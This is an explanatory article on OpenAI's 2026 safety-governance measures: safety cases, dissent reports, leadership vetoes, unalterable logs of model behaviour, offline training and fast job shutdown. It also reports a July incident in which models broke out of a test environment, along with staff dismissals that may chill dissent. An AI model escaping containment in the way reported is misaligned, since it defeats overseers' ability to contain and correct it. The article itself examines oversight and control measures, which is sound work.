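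Once the safety case is finished, another team member writes a dissent report. This person looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and each of them can veto the run. A senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews.

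The vetoes add more protection when the leaders think independently. If three people would each stop a dangerous run half the time, and their judgements were independent, the run would go ahead only about 12 per cent of the time. If all three relied on the same document and always made the same mistakes, it would go ahead half the time, as with a single reviewer. All three also work for a company that loses money and time when a run stops. A good dissent report could make their judgements more independent by giving them a second document to consider.

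The guidelines also require OpenAI to keep records of what models do during reinforcement learning, testing and internal use in a form that nobody can alter. This would make it much harder for a developer to run a test five times and delete four of the results. It would also have helped in a case like Boeing's, where investigators could not tell whether the company had ever shared a damaging result. But the records only help if someone reads them, and there could be a lot to read, given that Anthropic's search covered 481 million transcripts. They also cannot include the results of tests that the developer avoided running.

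Internal oversight bodies can see the safety cases, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify them. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, the company has to start a plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to investigate the cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings.

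### What OpenAI had put into practice by November

According to 卜, OpenAI reported in September that it was already introducing these measures internally. OpenAI published its next account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. By then the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

OpenAI made its most concrete progress in containment and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that training took place without an internet connection, and that a job stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet anyway. Staff could also stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of giving the order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI was monitoring every internal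 use in which a model had access to tools.

OpenAI made these changes after its models broke out of a test environment in July, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that an isolated computing environment was not enough to contain a highly capable model. A safety case that relied on isolation alone would have rested on a false claim, which a dissent report could have challenged beforehand. Whether it did would have depended on the writer's skill and how safe the writer felt disagreeing.

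Three former OpenAI employees have raised doubts about the second condition. Shortly after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent the company's safety oversight bodies a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety case programme. They argued that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak openly and unsure what they were allowed to do. The letter gives only their side. In it, they deny wrongdoing and answer allegations about leaks, contact with outside organisations and access to an executive's email. None of the allegations was about writing a dissent report.

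Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, an employee who has to write the next dissent report may read them as a warning. A company could reduce this risk by rotating the job, protecting the writer from dismissal for a fixed period, and sending the report to outside assessors and management at the same time. The assessors could then check whether the objections became milder over the years and, if so, ask the writers why.
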